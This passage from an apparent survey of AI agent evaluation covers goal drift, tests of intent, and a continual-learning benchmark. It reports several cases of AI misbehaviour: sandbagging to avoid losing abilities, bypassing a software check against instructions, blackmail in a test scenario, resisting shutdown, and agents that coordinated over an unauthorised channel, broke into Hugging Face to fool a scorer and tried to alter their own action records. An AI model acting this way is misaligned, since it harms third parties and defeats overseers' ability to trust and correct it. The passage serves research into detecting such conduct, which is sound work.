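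A successful probe shows that information is present in a form the probe can extract, but the model may not use that information. The probe may also be partly solving the maze itself from partial information. Arghal and colleagues checked for this by varying the size of the plan probe. If the probe were solving mazes, a larger one should have done better, but the largest didn't consistently outperform the middle-sized one.

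The researchers tested whether the model used this information by replacing some of its activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. If the model relied on those activations, its moves should have changed. Replacing a single layer's activations at the places where the probes had decoded the map had no effect. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced every layer at once, either where the model processed the grid or just before it gave its answer. Replacing everything the model computed about the grid is close to showing it a different grid, so this result gives little evidence about whether the model used the map that the probes found.

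Finding the goal's position inside the model is also fairly weak evidence of a goal, because the position was in the instructions and a model asked only to describe the grid would probably represent it too. Evidence of a goal would have to show that changing the representation changes what the model tries to reach. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) takes this approach, reading out a model's sub-goals and then intervening to see whether its output matches a different sub-goal.

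### Goal drift over long runs

An agent that pursues its goal at first may later stop pursuing it. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by giving agents a goal in their standing instructions and then exposing them to competing goals. The agents managed investments for a fictional firm over several simulated quarters. For example, an agent might have to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, while emails from the firm's backers and news about its rivals put pressure on it to pursue profit. The messages never directly told it to change its goal. Companies with lower emissions made less money, so the agent couldn't satisfy both goals.

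The drift score compares each run with a baseline run without pressure. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into clean companies in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, the drift is 0.2. Subtracting the baseline helps separate drift from inability, because an agent that can't tell which companies are clean will do badly in both runs. However, Arike and colleagues count a negative difference as zero before averaging, so random variation can give a small positive score to an agent that doesn't drift.

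The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the instructions only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents minimising emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents maximising profit. Telling an agent that the stated goal was its only goal, and to ignore the other one completely, reduced drift significantly in every case.

An agent that resists pressure may just be copying its own earlier purchases out of habit. Arike and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which habit leads to failure. The agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to cutting emissions and sell its polluting shares. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the first phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs. But after 64 steps (about 90,000 tokens) and with added pressure, it left many polluting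 shares unsold and scored 0.72 for drift through inaction.

Copying also seems to be the main cause of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions can't explain it. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replaced replies. Most of the correlations with the models' original drift were not statistically significant, and the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

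They also asked the agents to state their goals at the end, and the answers broadly matched the agents' behaviour. But an agent's writing can be a poor measure of the goals it pursues. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) searched 946 written plans from games of Risk for mentions of the final objective. Gemini mentioned it in 58.5% of its plans, Claude in 3.1% and GPT-5.1 in 0.4%. Turns with a mention gained 5.2 territories on average, compared with 4.1 for turns without one. However, Gemini mentioned the objective more often when it already held many territories, so the mentions may have followed success instead of causing it. An agent can also pursue the objective without mentioning it in its plans.

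Newer models do much better on the original pressure test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift over 30 steps in GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Qwen3-235B. They measured drift by what the agent held at each step:

$$\text{drift} = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{\text{money in aligned shares} - \text{money in misaligned shares}}{\text{total budget}}$$

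An agent with 70% of its budget in the right shares and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3. The score returns to zero if the agent corrects itself. The score doesn't subtract a baseline, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier scores.

Menon and colleagues then had each model take over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted over 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal in their instructions. In a longer test with a change of goal, GPT-5.1 was the only model that always recovered fully within ten steps. The others usually recognised the new goal and invested new money correctly, but kept shares they should have sold.

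Some of the apparent drift was misunderstanding, since GPT-5-mini did much better when the instructions stated clearly that the budget included shares the fund already held. In the takeover test, each new model continued the same GPT-4o-mini run ten times, so a different run might have produced different results. Menon and colleagues tried a similar test in a simulated emergency room and found that the effect of an earlier agent's behaviour depended heavily on the setting.

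The values a model acquired in training affect which way it drifts. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) compared three pairs of values in three models. The agents readily broke instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but followed instructions that protected either. Violations tended to increase over time, and comments in the code could provoke them. Someone able to edit the code could therefore invent a security concern to make an agent break its owner's instructions. The study did little to test what caused the drift.

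### The order of the tests

In the shop, a tester should first check whether the agent can read an invoice, calculate a margin and predict how a price will affect sales. If the agent can't do these things, the tester can't infer much about its goals from its later failures.

The tester next presents decisions where pursuing the goal would lead to different prices than following the agent's likely habits. For instance, the café might halve the price of its beans, so that a 60% markup would leave the shop with no coffee customers. The tester can then check whether "protect the margin" predicts the agent's prices better than "add 60%" or "repeat yesterday's price". Comparing against these habits is a stricter test than comparing against random choice, which almost any sensible agent will beat.

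If the goal predicts the agent's behaviour best, the tester can give the agent the whole job and compare the result with what its abilities would allow, for the parts where that can be calculated. Long runs come next, because they take the most time and because drift can be measured only if the agent has a goal to begin with. They should include pressure from customers and suppliers, a change in the owner's goal, and a run that starts from the records of an agent that had been ignoring the margin. Probes come last, because they require access to the model's activations, which companies often don't provide, and because the tester needs the behavioural results to check them against.

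Published results for these tests cover different generations of models. The drift tests cover the newest, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Arghal and colleagues probed only GPT-OSS-20B, and MacDermott and colleagues applied MEG to simulated agents in a grid, not to a language model. The newest models scored on the ability-adjusted test seem to be Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, but couldn't score them systematically because the models kept making up measurements instead of waiting for them.

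## Working out what a system intended

Goal-directedness describes a pattern across many decisions, but people often need to explain a single one. Suppose the shop's agent deletes a file of customer complaints about its prices an hour before the owner's weekly review. If the agent mistook the file for a duplicate, a clearer file name should prevent a repeat. If it was hiding the complaints, it may find another way to hide them, and the owner has reason to doubt its other reports.

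### A more exact definition of intent

Ward and colleagues turn their plain-words test of intent into a formula. In simplified form, an agent that took action $a$ intended the outcomes $Y$ if there is some other action $a'$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid a',\ Y \text{ fixed as } a \text{ would have made it}]$$

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. $U$ is how much the agent values the result, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ uses the agent's own beliefs.

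Suppose the shop's agent that cut coffee from £6 a bag to £3 has 40 bags, cares only about revenue, and expects to sell all 40 at £3 or 10 at £6. The cut raises its expected revenue from £60 to £120. If all 40 bags were certain to sell at either price, £6 would bring in £240 and the agent would have no reason to cut the price. The agent therefore intended to clear the stock. If the café next door were certain to lose customers at either price, the agent would still make the cut, because £6 would still bring in only £60, so it did not intend to hurt the café.

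The philosopher Michael Bratman treats intentions as commitments to a plan. Ward and colleagues cite his work in connection with their rule that steps towards a goal count as intended. Their definition also covers commitments about the future, because it applies to an agent's whole policy, which specifies what the agent does in each situation.

An agent can't intend an outcome that it believes it can't affect. Suppose a video service's recommendation program scores a point whenever someone keeps watching, and a viewer falls asleep with the app running. The program scores points, but it did not intend this, because the video would have kept playing whatever it recommended.

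A tester usually can't see what an agent values or believes, so Ward and colleagues offer a second version of the definition that needs only behaviour, in which the tester fixes the outcome in advance and sees whether the agent acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always takes the best available action, however its surroundings change, and switches actions only when the new one is strictly better.

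A simple example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. Researchers trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for it to run there. Another agent had trained with coins in many places. When the coin was in front of it, that agent stopped heading for the end, so it had intended to get the coin.

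The behavioural test can give misleading results with language models. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate some French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make this explosive, GPT-4 refused. A naive reading is that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped translating once the user was guaranteed to know how. But the added sentence also named the explosive, which may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was or give more weight to avoiding harm. The main hazard in experiments of this kind is an edit that changes more than intended.

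### Investigating one act

An investigator first has to reproduce the act by restoring the same instructions, files and messages and running the agent many times, since it may delete the complaints in only some of the runs. Without knowing how often this happens under the original conditions, the investigator can't tell whether a later change had any effect.

The investigator then lists possible causes and works out a prediction from each. For the deleted complaints, the list might look like this.

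| Possible cause | Change to the situation | Expected result if this was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion: the agent took the file for a duplicate | Give the file a distinctive name | Deletions stop |
| Ambiguous instructions: the owner wrote "tidy the folder before I look" | Leave out that sentence | Deletions stop |
| Error: the agent meant to delete a different file | Fill the file with praise instead of complaints | Deletions continue at the same rate |
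| Role-play: the agent took the shop for a story about a rogue AI | Replace details that seem fictional | Deletions stop |
| Test awareness: the agent thought someone was testing it | Remove the signs of a test | The rate changes, in either direction |
| A harmful aim: the agent was hiding the complaints | Tell the agent that the owner has already read them | Deletions stop |

It is best to change one feature at a time at first, because if an agent stops the behavior after three changes, any of them could be the reason. Removing "tidy the folder" is a better test of ambiguity than adding "never delete complaints", since a direct order might stop both a confused agent and a deceitful one.

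Finally, the investigator weighs the results. Suppose they initially put the probability that the agent was hiding the complaints at 10%, then find that it stops deleting complaints once the owner has read them. If that result is five times as likely when the agent was hiding them as when it wasn't, the probability rises to 36%. A second independent result of the same strength would raise it to 74%. Two experiments that share a flaw, such as including a sentence that also makes the agent more careful, provide little more evidence than one.

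### What case studies have found

*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper, follows much the same procedure in six simulated settings where AI agents do something worrying. The researchers read each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, for possible causes, then tested those causes by changing the setting. They had no independent record of the true causes, so they looked for agreement between different kinds of experiment.

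Aditya and Gerson describe one such case in a forum post on this work. The model Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money. It found in the company's files that the main client was using the product to watch and target an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, it added a warning to the email. It never added one when the researchers replaced the surveillance with mundane content.

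Removing the ethical content from the files cut the rate from 65% to 35%. Removing the legal concerns or the risk to investors had about a third of that effect. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several of these motives together. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself but lowered the rate once other motives were gone. Changing one feature at a time can therefore miss a cause that a stronger one masks, so a careful investigator also tries combinations.

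Kimi's explanations would have misled an investigator. They included many reasons at once, and the ethical reason was not the most common, although removing the ethical content had the largest effect.

Whether Kimi gave the warning also depended on the recipient. It did so in 88% of runs when the email was going to the company's board, 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. Aditya and Gerson argue that a model moved purely by ethics would have treated recipients more evenly, and that the recipient's financial stake seems to have influenced Kimi. The comparison is somewhat imperfect, because telling a board about its own company's client is ordinary reporting, while telling a journalist is a leak.

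*Model Incrimination* also examined why a related model, Kimi K2 Thinking, takes shortcuts. The researchers asked the model to add an automatic check to some software. Errors already in the software then blocked it from saving its work, and in 13% of runs it bypassed the check, against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors. It took fewer shortcuts when there were fewer errors, as would be expected if the effort involved was the cause. It never advised others to leave the errors alone, as it sometimes should have if it had misunderstood the task.

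This is good evidence that the shortcuts came from a disposition to avoid effort, but it doesn't show whether the model recognised that the user would object. To test that, the researchers let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. They expected a model that was hiding something to choose a narrow review. The model did not choose a narrow review more often after taking a shortcut, but it might have suspected a test or failed to see the point of the choice, so the researchers treat the result only as an absence of evidence.

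### The dispute over o3

Aditya and Gerson also discuss a case of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. A model had to answer arithmetic questions, and its documentation warned that if it scored above 50%, the developers would not deploy it and would remove its knowledge of arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3 both sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. Such behaviour could come from a wish to be deployed or to keep an ability, but R1's reasoning suggested that it had often read the warning as an instruction to do badly.

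Two sets of edits made the warning look less like an instruction, without telling the model to do its best. Each set eliminated the sandbagging in both models. The post concluded that ambiguity fully explained the behaviour.

A critic who had worked on an earlier study of o3 objected that a model misreading warnings as instructions should do so whatever the warning threatens. In that study, o3 underperformed when the threatened consequence concerned deployment or the loss of an ability, but not when it was something unrelated. The critic added that finding an edit that makes bad behaviour disappear proves little, because investigators can nearly always find one.

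Aditya and Gerson replied that they had designed the edits to remove only the confusion. They had developed the edits on R1 and applied them unchanged to o3, so they had not searched for edits that happened to work on o3. But they said their conclusion about o3 was badly worded, and they now call their results consistent with confusion but "far from conclusive". They remain confident about R1, whose full reasoning they could read.

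The two sides' claims are mostly compatible. The critic claims only that confusion doesn't explain all of o3's sandbagging, and the pattern across different consequences supports that. The edits show that confusion could explain the behaviour in one setting. Neither result measures how much of o3's behaviour came from each cause.

### Why a system's own account is weak evidence

A model's chain of thought is the best place to look for possible causes of its behavior, but it can't show which one was responsible. Kimi's reasoning often contained arguments for both revealing and hiding the client. In one run, Kimi wrote that it could not gloss over the concerns, but the model grader classified the resulting email as disclosing nothing.

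Explanations given after the event are even weaker evidence of intent. The critic in the o3 dispute noted that when o3 graded its own sandbagging transcripts, it concluded that nobody would believe it had been confused. But a model reading a transcript later is in much the same position as any other reader, and o3 might have reached the same conclusion about another model's transcript if told it was its own.

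Written reasoning deserves more weight when it predicts what the model does next and when the model has no reason to expect a hostile reader. Even then, an experiment gives better evidence. If an agent writes that it deleted a file of complaints because they were duplicates, an investigator can rename the file and run the agent again to see whether it still deletes the file.

### Test awareness

Test awareness is a system's recognition that someone is probably evaluating it. Testers have long worried that it makes systems look better than they are, and an early result fitted that worry. According to Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found in 2025 that reasoning about being evaluated caused a model to take fewer covert actions.

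In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind found that recognising a test did not reliably make the company's Gemini model behave better. Gravity7 reports that the effect depended on how Gemini interpreted the test's purpose. It behaved unethically more often when it interpreted a scenario as a puzzle or a hacking game. In one run, it reasoned that blackmailing a character called Kyle was plainly the "solution".

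*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports a similar pattern in tests of sabotage. Gemini tended to play along when it detected a fictional scenario, and if the scenario was about a misaligned AI, it took that role. Its other main failing was to pursue a goal so hard that it ignored unstated limits, and this seemed to get worse in more capable models.

Test awareness may have raised or lowered the measured rate of bad behavior, so a tester can't assume that a system will behave at least as badly in real use as it does in the test. Role-play doesn't fully excuse the behavior either, because a real situation can also look like a puzzle, and a model's reasoning that nothing is real may be a rationalization for what it was going to do anyway.

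Aditya and Gerson distinguish between a model noticing that its surroundings are artificial and also working out what the tester is looking for. The model knows how to make itself look good only in the second case. In the email experiment, Kimi mentioned a possible test in fewer than 10% of runs, and it warned investors about equally often in those runs and the rest. This is some evidence that suspecting a test didn't affect its behaviour, but a model may suspect a test without writing it down. A stronger check is to vary the clues, for example by replacing an implausible company name, and see whether behaviour changes.

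### Running many experiments at once

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns across 23 models and 11 simulated settings, rather than doing a case study of one model in one situation. In each setting, a model could do something people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended shutting the model down. The researchers varied 12 factors independently and collected more than 600,000 runs.

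Six of the factors were "strategic", meaning that they affected whether the forbidden act would serve some goal. They included a conflict between the model's goals and people's, a threat to replace the model, and whether the act would succeed. The other six included the date, irrelevant filler text, and instructions to act independently. For each model and setting, the researchers estimated the effects with a logistic regression:

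$$\Pr(\text{forbidden act}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12}))}}$$

Here $b$ sets the starting rate, and $c_i(F_i)$ is the effect of giving factor $F_i$ a particular value. The formula measures effects by how much they multiply the odds. A rise from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50% or from 96% to 98% roughly doubles the odds. Removing the ethical content in the Kimi experiment divided the odds of a warning by about 3.4.

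Järviniemi and colleagues compare changes in behaviour because a raw rate is hard to interpret. If a model resists shutdown in 5% of runs, it may tend to protect itself, or the scenario may just provoke strange behaviour. If the rate stays at 5% when nothing threatens the model, self-protection is a poor explanation.

Searching for bad behaviour can distort this comparison. Suppose a tester keeps rewriting a scenario that includes a threat until a model misbehaves, and then removes the threat. Misbehaviour will probably fall, because the tester chose wording that happened to work with the threat in place. Järviniemi and colleagues had to adjust their scenarios to get forbidden behaviour, because the models showed almost none at first. They reduced the distortion by trying out their adjustments on random combinations of factors and on randomly chosen models.

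Strategic and non-strategic factors predicted behaviour about equally well. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, putting that goal in conflict with people's, telling it not to act in ways people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. Overall, strategic factors were no more or less important in more capable models. More capable models did seem more sensitive to conflicts between goals, but individual models varied a lot.

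These results suggest that forbidden acts are neither all calculated nor all accidents of wording. They are weaker evidence about harmful aims, because a model that acts on a goal in its instructions counts as responding to a strategic factor, although it may only be obeying too eagerly. The researchers also describe their division of the factors as a judgement call. The formula adds the effects together, so it could miss a factor that matters only when others are absent, such as the choice of country for Kimi.

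*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system from a research programme at Anthropic that automates the investigation. CHIVE collects 30 responses to each prompt and uses a model to pick out unexpected behaviour. An AI investigator then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt each time and measuring how often the behaviour recurs. A separate model grades how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

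The model Gemma made a mistake in a piece of code, apparently because two values had misleading names. If that explanation is right, better names will prevent the mistake, which anyone can check. Karvonen and colleagues judge explanations by such predictions because the true cause is usually unknown. With 30 responses per version, only large effects are clear, because the margin of error on the difference between two versions is around 25 percentage points when a behaviour occurs about half the time.

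The researchers used these experiments to test three tools that read a model's activations. An AI agent saw a transcript and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. Agents with the tools did no better than agents with only the transcript. The tools often described both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that caused it, but almost never the connection between them.

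Most of the behaviour in this test was simple, such as a coding slip or an odd choice in a story, so the tools may be more useful for elaborate deception. But companies sometimes use such tools to support claims like "the model thought its action was legitimate". Such a claim is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it thought the action was illegitimate, which is a prediction that an experiment could test. Karvonen and colleagues think the tools' output is only suggestive without that experiment.

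Training models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour worked better. Two Qwen models improved substantially, including on a kind of question that their training had not covered. This makes self-reports more promising, though a model can learn to predict its behaviour without any special access to the causes of that behaviour.

### Motive in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research examine the records over six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did and why they seem to have done it.

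About 1,200 agents had found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Stealing answers seems to have mattered less. The evidence came from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents, including their reasoning.

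Ward and colleagues' test helps to show why this conclusion is plausible. The agents already had a way to produce the output that the evaluation asked for. If that had been all they wanted, they would have had no reason to attack anyone. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the output, and information about the scorer would help them get past that check. OpenAI had not included any such check, so the agents' motive makes sense only in light of their false belief.

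The records are also evidence against some innocent explanations. The agents had clear instructions about which method they could use, and they discussed this rule at length. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. An isolated error is also unlikely, because more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined in. The agents knew they were being tested, since they constantly discussed how the test would score them, but this did not restrain them.

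Other motives are harder to separate. METR found that agents were generally inclined to help fellow agents, and some ran experiments for the group that risked failing their own tasks. Loyalty may explain this, but many of them had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets, and other agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Some may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included cooperation, but the inquiry did not cover that question.

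At least 20% of the agents showed an interest in altering the records of their own actions. In every case METR saw, their stated purpose was to fool the scorer, not to deceive people. They showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it. This makes it somewhat better evidence of their intent than reasoning written for an audience.

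METR could not run the most informative experiments. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated after the incident, so METR could not reproduce the attack and change one feature. An investigator with access to the model could give it solvable tasks in a closed simulation, or tell it that the scorer checks only the final output, and see whether it still attacked. Without such tests, the finding about motive rests on what the agents wrote and how well their actions fitted it.

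METR also had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading because there was so much material. These AI readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found that the AI readers made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, so their summaries may have been too charitable. METR saw no sign that the AI readers had lied but could not rule it out.

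### Whether to speak of intent at all

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that anyone can yet say with confidence when a language model is being strategically deceptive, because that requires knowing what the model believes and is trying to achieve. They argue that finding this out is difficult at best, and that at worst the facts about current models may not settle the question.

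One example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. The same ambiguity arises with an AI model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications. They rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It could have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or it could have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities.

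Smith and colleagues raise two further problems. A model that lies in a fictional scenario may be playing a part, not trying to deceive anyone. A prompt can also sometimes change what a model seems to believe, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may still be honest.

The usual reply is that ascribing intent is justified when it helps predict behaviour, which is also Dennett's standard for ascribing goals. Smith and colleagues partly agree, since they also recommend changing the situation to distinguish strategy from habit. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, habit becomes more likely. An investigator could test the loan model by removing the monitor and giving the model a chance to adapt. A model that had been hiding its reasons might then mention nationality openly, while one with a habit would probably go on writing as before.

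This reply works only where someone can run the experiment. A habit and a strategy might produce the same behaviour in every test that is safe to run, and differ only when a powerful system has a real chance to escape control. The tests would then leave open the most important question, which is whether the system is following a habit or a strategy.

Salvaggio (2026) makes a more political objection in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*. He accepts that asking what a model is trying to do can be useful, but he opposes treating this as the only explanation worth having and reading a model's text as evidence of real beliefs. In his view, the AI industry does both, and this shifts responsibility from the companies that design the systems to the systems themselves. He wants people to also ask what the designers were trying to make the model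 do.

The experiments in this field largely avoid Salvaggio's complaint about reading text as belief, because they check a model's words against its behaviour. His point about design usefully adds to any finding about motive. In the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, 30% to 40% of the targets were, by its creators' estimate, impossible to break into by the required method, and METR thinks that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The agents' apparent motive helps to predict what similar agents will try next. But people can fix the impossible tasks, and Salvaggio is right that explaining what the agents wanted should not distract from who gave them those tasks.

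## Measuring whether experience improves performance

Researchers test intent by running an agent many times from the same starting point, with no memory of earlier runs. To test whether an agent learns from outcomes, they compare its results with and without memory of earlier runs.

### Building the test

A tester could run this comparison on the shop's agent in a simulation.

1. Write a series of tasks that share a regularity the agent can't know in advance. In the simulated shop, regulars who pay more than £10 for an umbrella stay away for a week.
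2. Give the agent feedback from which it could work out the regularity, such as each day's sales and a count of which regulars came in.
3. Run the agent through the series with its memory intact. Then run it on the same tasks and erase its memory after each one, which gives the stateless baseline.
4. Change the regularity partway through. After 20 mornings, an office block opens nearby, and most umbrella buyers are now commuters who come back whatever they paid. An agent that relies on its old notes will charge too little.
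5. Repeat the series in several orders, so that an easy or lucky start can't pass for learning.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) follow much the same procedure in *Continual Learning Bench*. They argue that testers can't just string together questions from existing benchmarks, because earlier questions usually teach little about later ones and a strong model can answer them without learning anything during the test. For each of their own tasks, two or three experts in the field checked that it was realistic and that a system with a memory ought to do better.

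### Gain and normalised gain

Suppose the tester scores the agent's prices from 0 to 1 and gets these averages.

| Mornings | With memory | Without memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 11–20 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 21–30 (office block opens) | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| 31–40 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| All | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The agent's score with memory rose by 0.30 over the first 20 mornings. That rise alone proves nothing, because the copy without memory also improved, by 0.10. The later mornings were probably easier. A falling score can hide learning in the same way if the tasks get harder. The gain removes this effect by comparing the two versions on the same task. For task $t$, it is

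$$g_t = r_t^{\text{mem}} - r_t^{0}$$

where $r_t^{\text{mem}}$ is the score with memory and $r_t^{0}$ is the score at the stateless baseline. After the office block opened, the gain was briefly negative because the agent's notes were out of date.

Gains on different tasks use different scales, such as poker winnings and database queries. To average them, Asawa and colleagues divide each gain by the most the system could have gained:

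$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{\,\text{mem}} - \bar{r}^{\,0}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\,0}}$$

The bars denote averages over all tasks in a series, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible average score. In the shop, the normalised gain is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25% of the possible improvement. Researchers have used the same formula to measure how much students learn from physics courses.

A normalised gain should be reported with the raw scores. An agent that goes from 0.90 to 0.925 also gets 25%, but near the top of the scale a small chance variation in the score can produce a gain that large. A large gain can also come from a very low baseline. On one of Asawa and colleagues' tasks, the system with the largest gain of the twelve tested had done so badly without memory that it still had the lowest score with it.

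### Continual Learning Bench

Continual Learning Bench has 301 problems in six series of tasks. One series consists of 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon products and reviews. The column names are cryptic abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The system can run up to 15 exploratory queries for each question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries that the system used, and a wrong answer scores 0. A system that remembers where the electronics reviews are might need one query where a system without memory needs three.

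After question 20, updated electronics prices appear in a new database column, but the old column remains, so a query based on an old note will still run and return an outdated price. The best system on this series, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 22.1 out of 40 with memory and 8.2 without, a normalised gain of 44%. Asawa and colleagues found that systems often kept using mistaken early assumptions about the database even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

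Sonnet 4.6 with plain context, which keeps the whole history in the context window, had the best result over all six series, with an average normalised gain of 25.4%. The published totals give the following normalised gains for that system and two that ran on GPT-5.4, one with plain context and the other with Mem0, a memory program that extracts facts from the history and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step.

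| Series | What a system could carry over | Sonnet 4.6, plain context | GPT-5.4, plain context | GPT-5.4, Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasts | Growth rates of products and stores | 71% | 57% | 42% |
| Database questions | Names and formats | 25% | 24% | 36% |
| Radio monitoring | Transmitters that have gone silent | 24% | 38% | 20% |
| Bug fixes | The layout of two software projects | 23% | 7% | 27% |
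| Patient survival | Risk factors that five studies share | 7% | −2% | −3% |
| Poker | The opponents' habits | 3% | −4% | −2% |
| Average | | 25.4% | 20.1% | 20.2% |

The best system's gains on patient survival and poker were minimal, but its gain on bug fixes was about as large as its gain on radio monitoring. Asawa and colleagues describe the bug-fix gain as minimal too. Other systems did worse on bug fixes, and four of the twelve scored lower with memory than without.

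Memory can make performance worse. When Sonnet 4.6 kept a notepad that it rewrote as it played, its poker winnings over 120 hands fell from 317 times the minimum bet to 115 times. Its opponents played by fixed rules that it could have learned, but it apparently drew the wrong lessons.

Some of the gain comes from remembering things other than the outcomes of the system's own actions. In radio monitoring, a system benefits from remembering transmitters it saw in earlier scans, and those transmitters appear whatever the system does. In the survival series, the system gets no scores between problems. Poker is the clearest test of learning from the results of one's own actions, but the best system's gain in poker was too small to distinguish from zero. A tester could isolate this kind of learning by adding a third version of each system that remembers everything except how its own actions turned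 out.

A perfect database score requires answering every question, including the first, without looking at the database. No learner could do that, so the 25.4% also doesn't mean that the system learned a quarter of what there was to learn. Human results would help to show how high a score is attainable. In November 2026, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still covered the same twelve systems, and a human baseline was in progress. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

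### Plain context and memory systems

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. The support for this depends on the model and the memory system.

| Model | Plain context | Notepad | Mem0 | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 8.6 ± 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | 9.4 ± 3.0 | – | – |

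These figures are normalised gains in percent, with 95% margins of error. ACE keeps a playbook of lessons and updates it after every problem. Plain context clearly beat the notepad with Sonnet, and it beat both the notepad and ACE with GPT-5.4. ACE was the most expensive system, at $63 for a full run compared with $18 for plain context. Mem0 cost the same as plain context and gained just as much, but the margins are so wide that either could be ahead by about 11 points. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, which gives somewhat different figures from the paper, Mem0 leads plain context by 22.4% to 18.9%.

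The true uncertainty is larger than these margins suggest. Asawa and colleagues ran most systems five times with memory but only once without, and calculated their margins as if the single baseline run were exact. On patient survival, GPT-5.4 without memory scored 0.85 in the Mem0 set-up, 0.99 in the plain-context set-up and 1.38 in the notepad set-up. The three set-ups should be nearly the same without memory, so much of that difference is probably chance. Because of its high baseline, the notepad shows a 48% loss on survival, which lowers its average over the six series to 7.8%. Its average over the other five is 19%, and its leaderboard figure is 15.6%.

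Continual Learning Bench also favours plain context because its series are short, with between 12 and 120 problems each. A memory system is most useful when the history no longer fits in the context window, as with three years of a shop's records. The benchmark's results show that summarising a history can lose useful details, but they don't show what works best over years.

### Retaining old lessons and absorbing new ones

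Asawa and colleagues split the gain into two parts to find out why systems differ. They call each stretch of a series with the same conditions a variant. On the first problem of a new variant, a system has only its older experience to go on, so any gain there comes from retaining old lessons. On the later problems, it can also use feedback from the new conditions, and they count that gain as absorbing new lessons. With $f$ as the fraction of problems that come first in their variant, the split is

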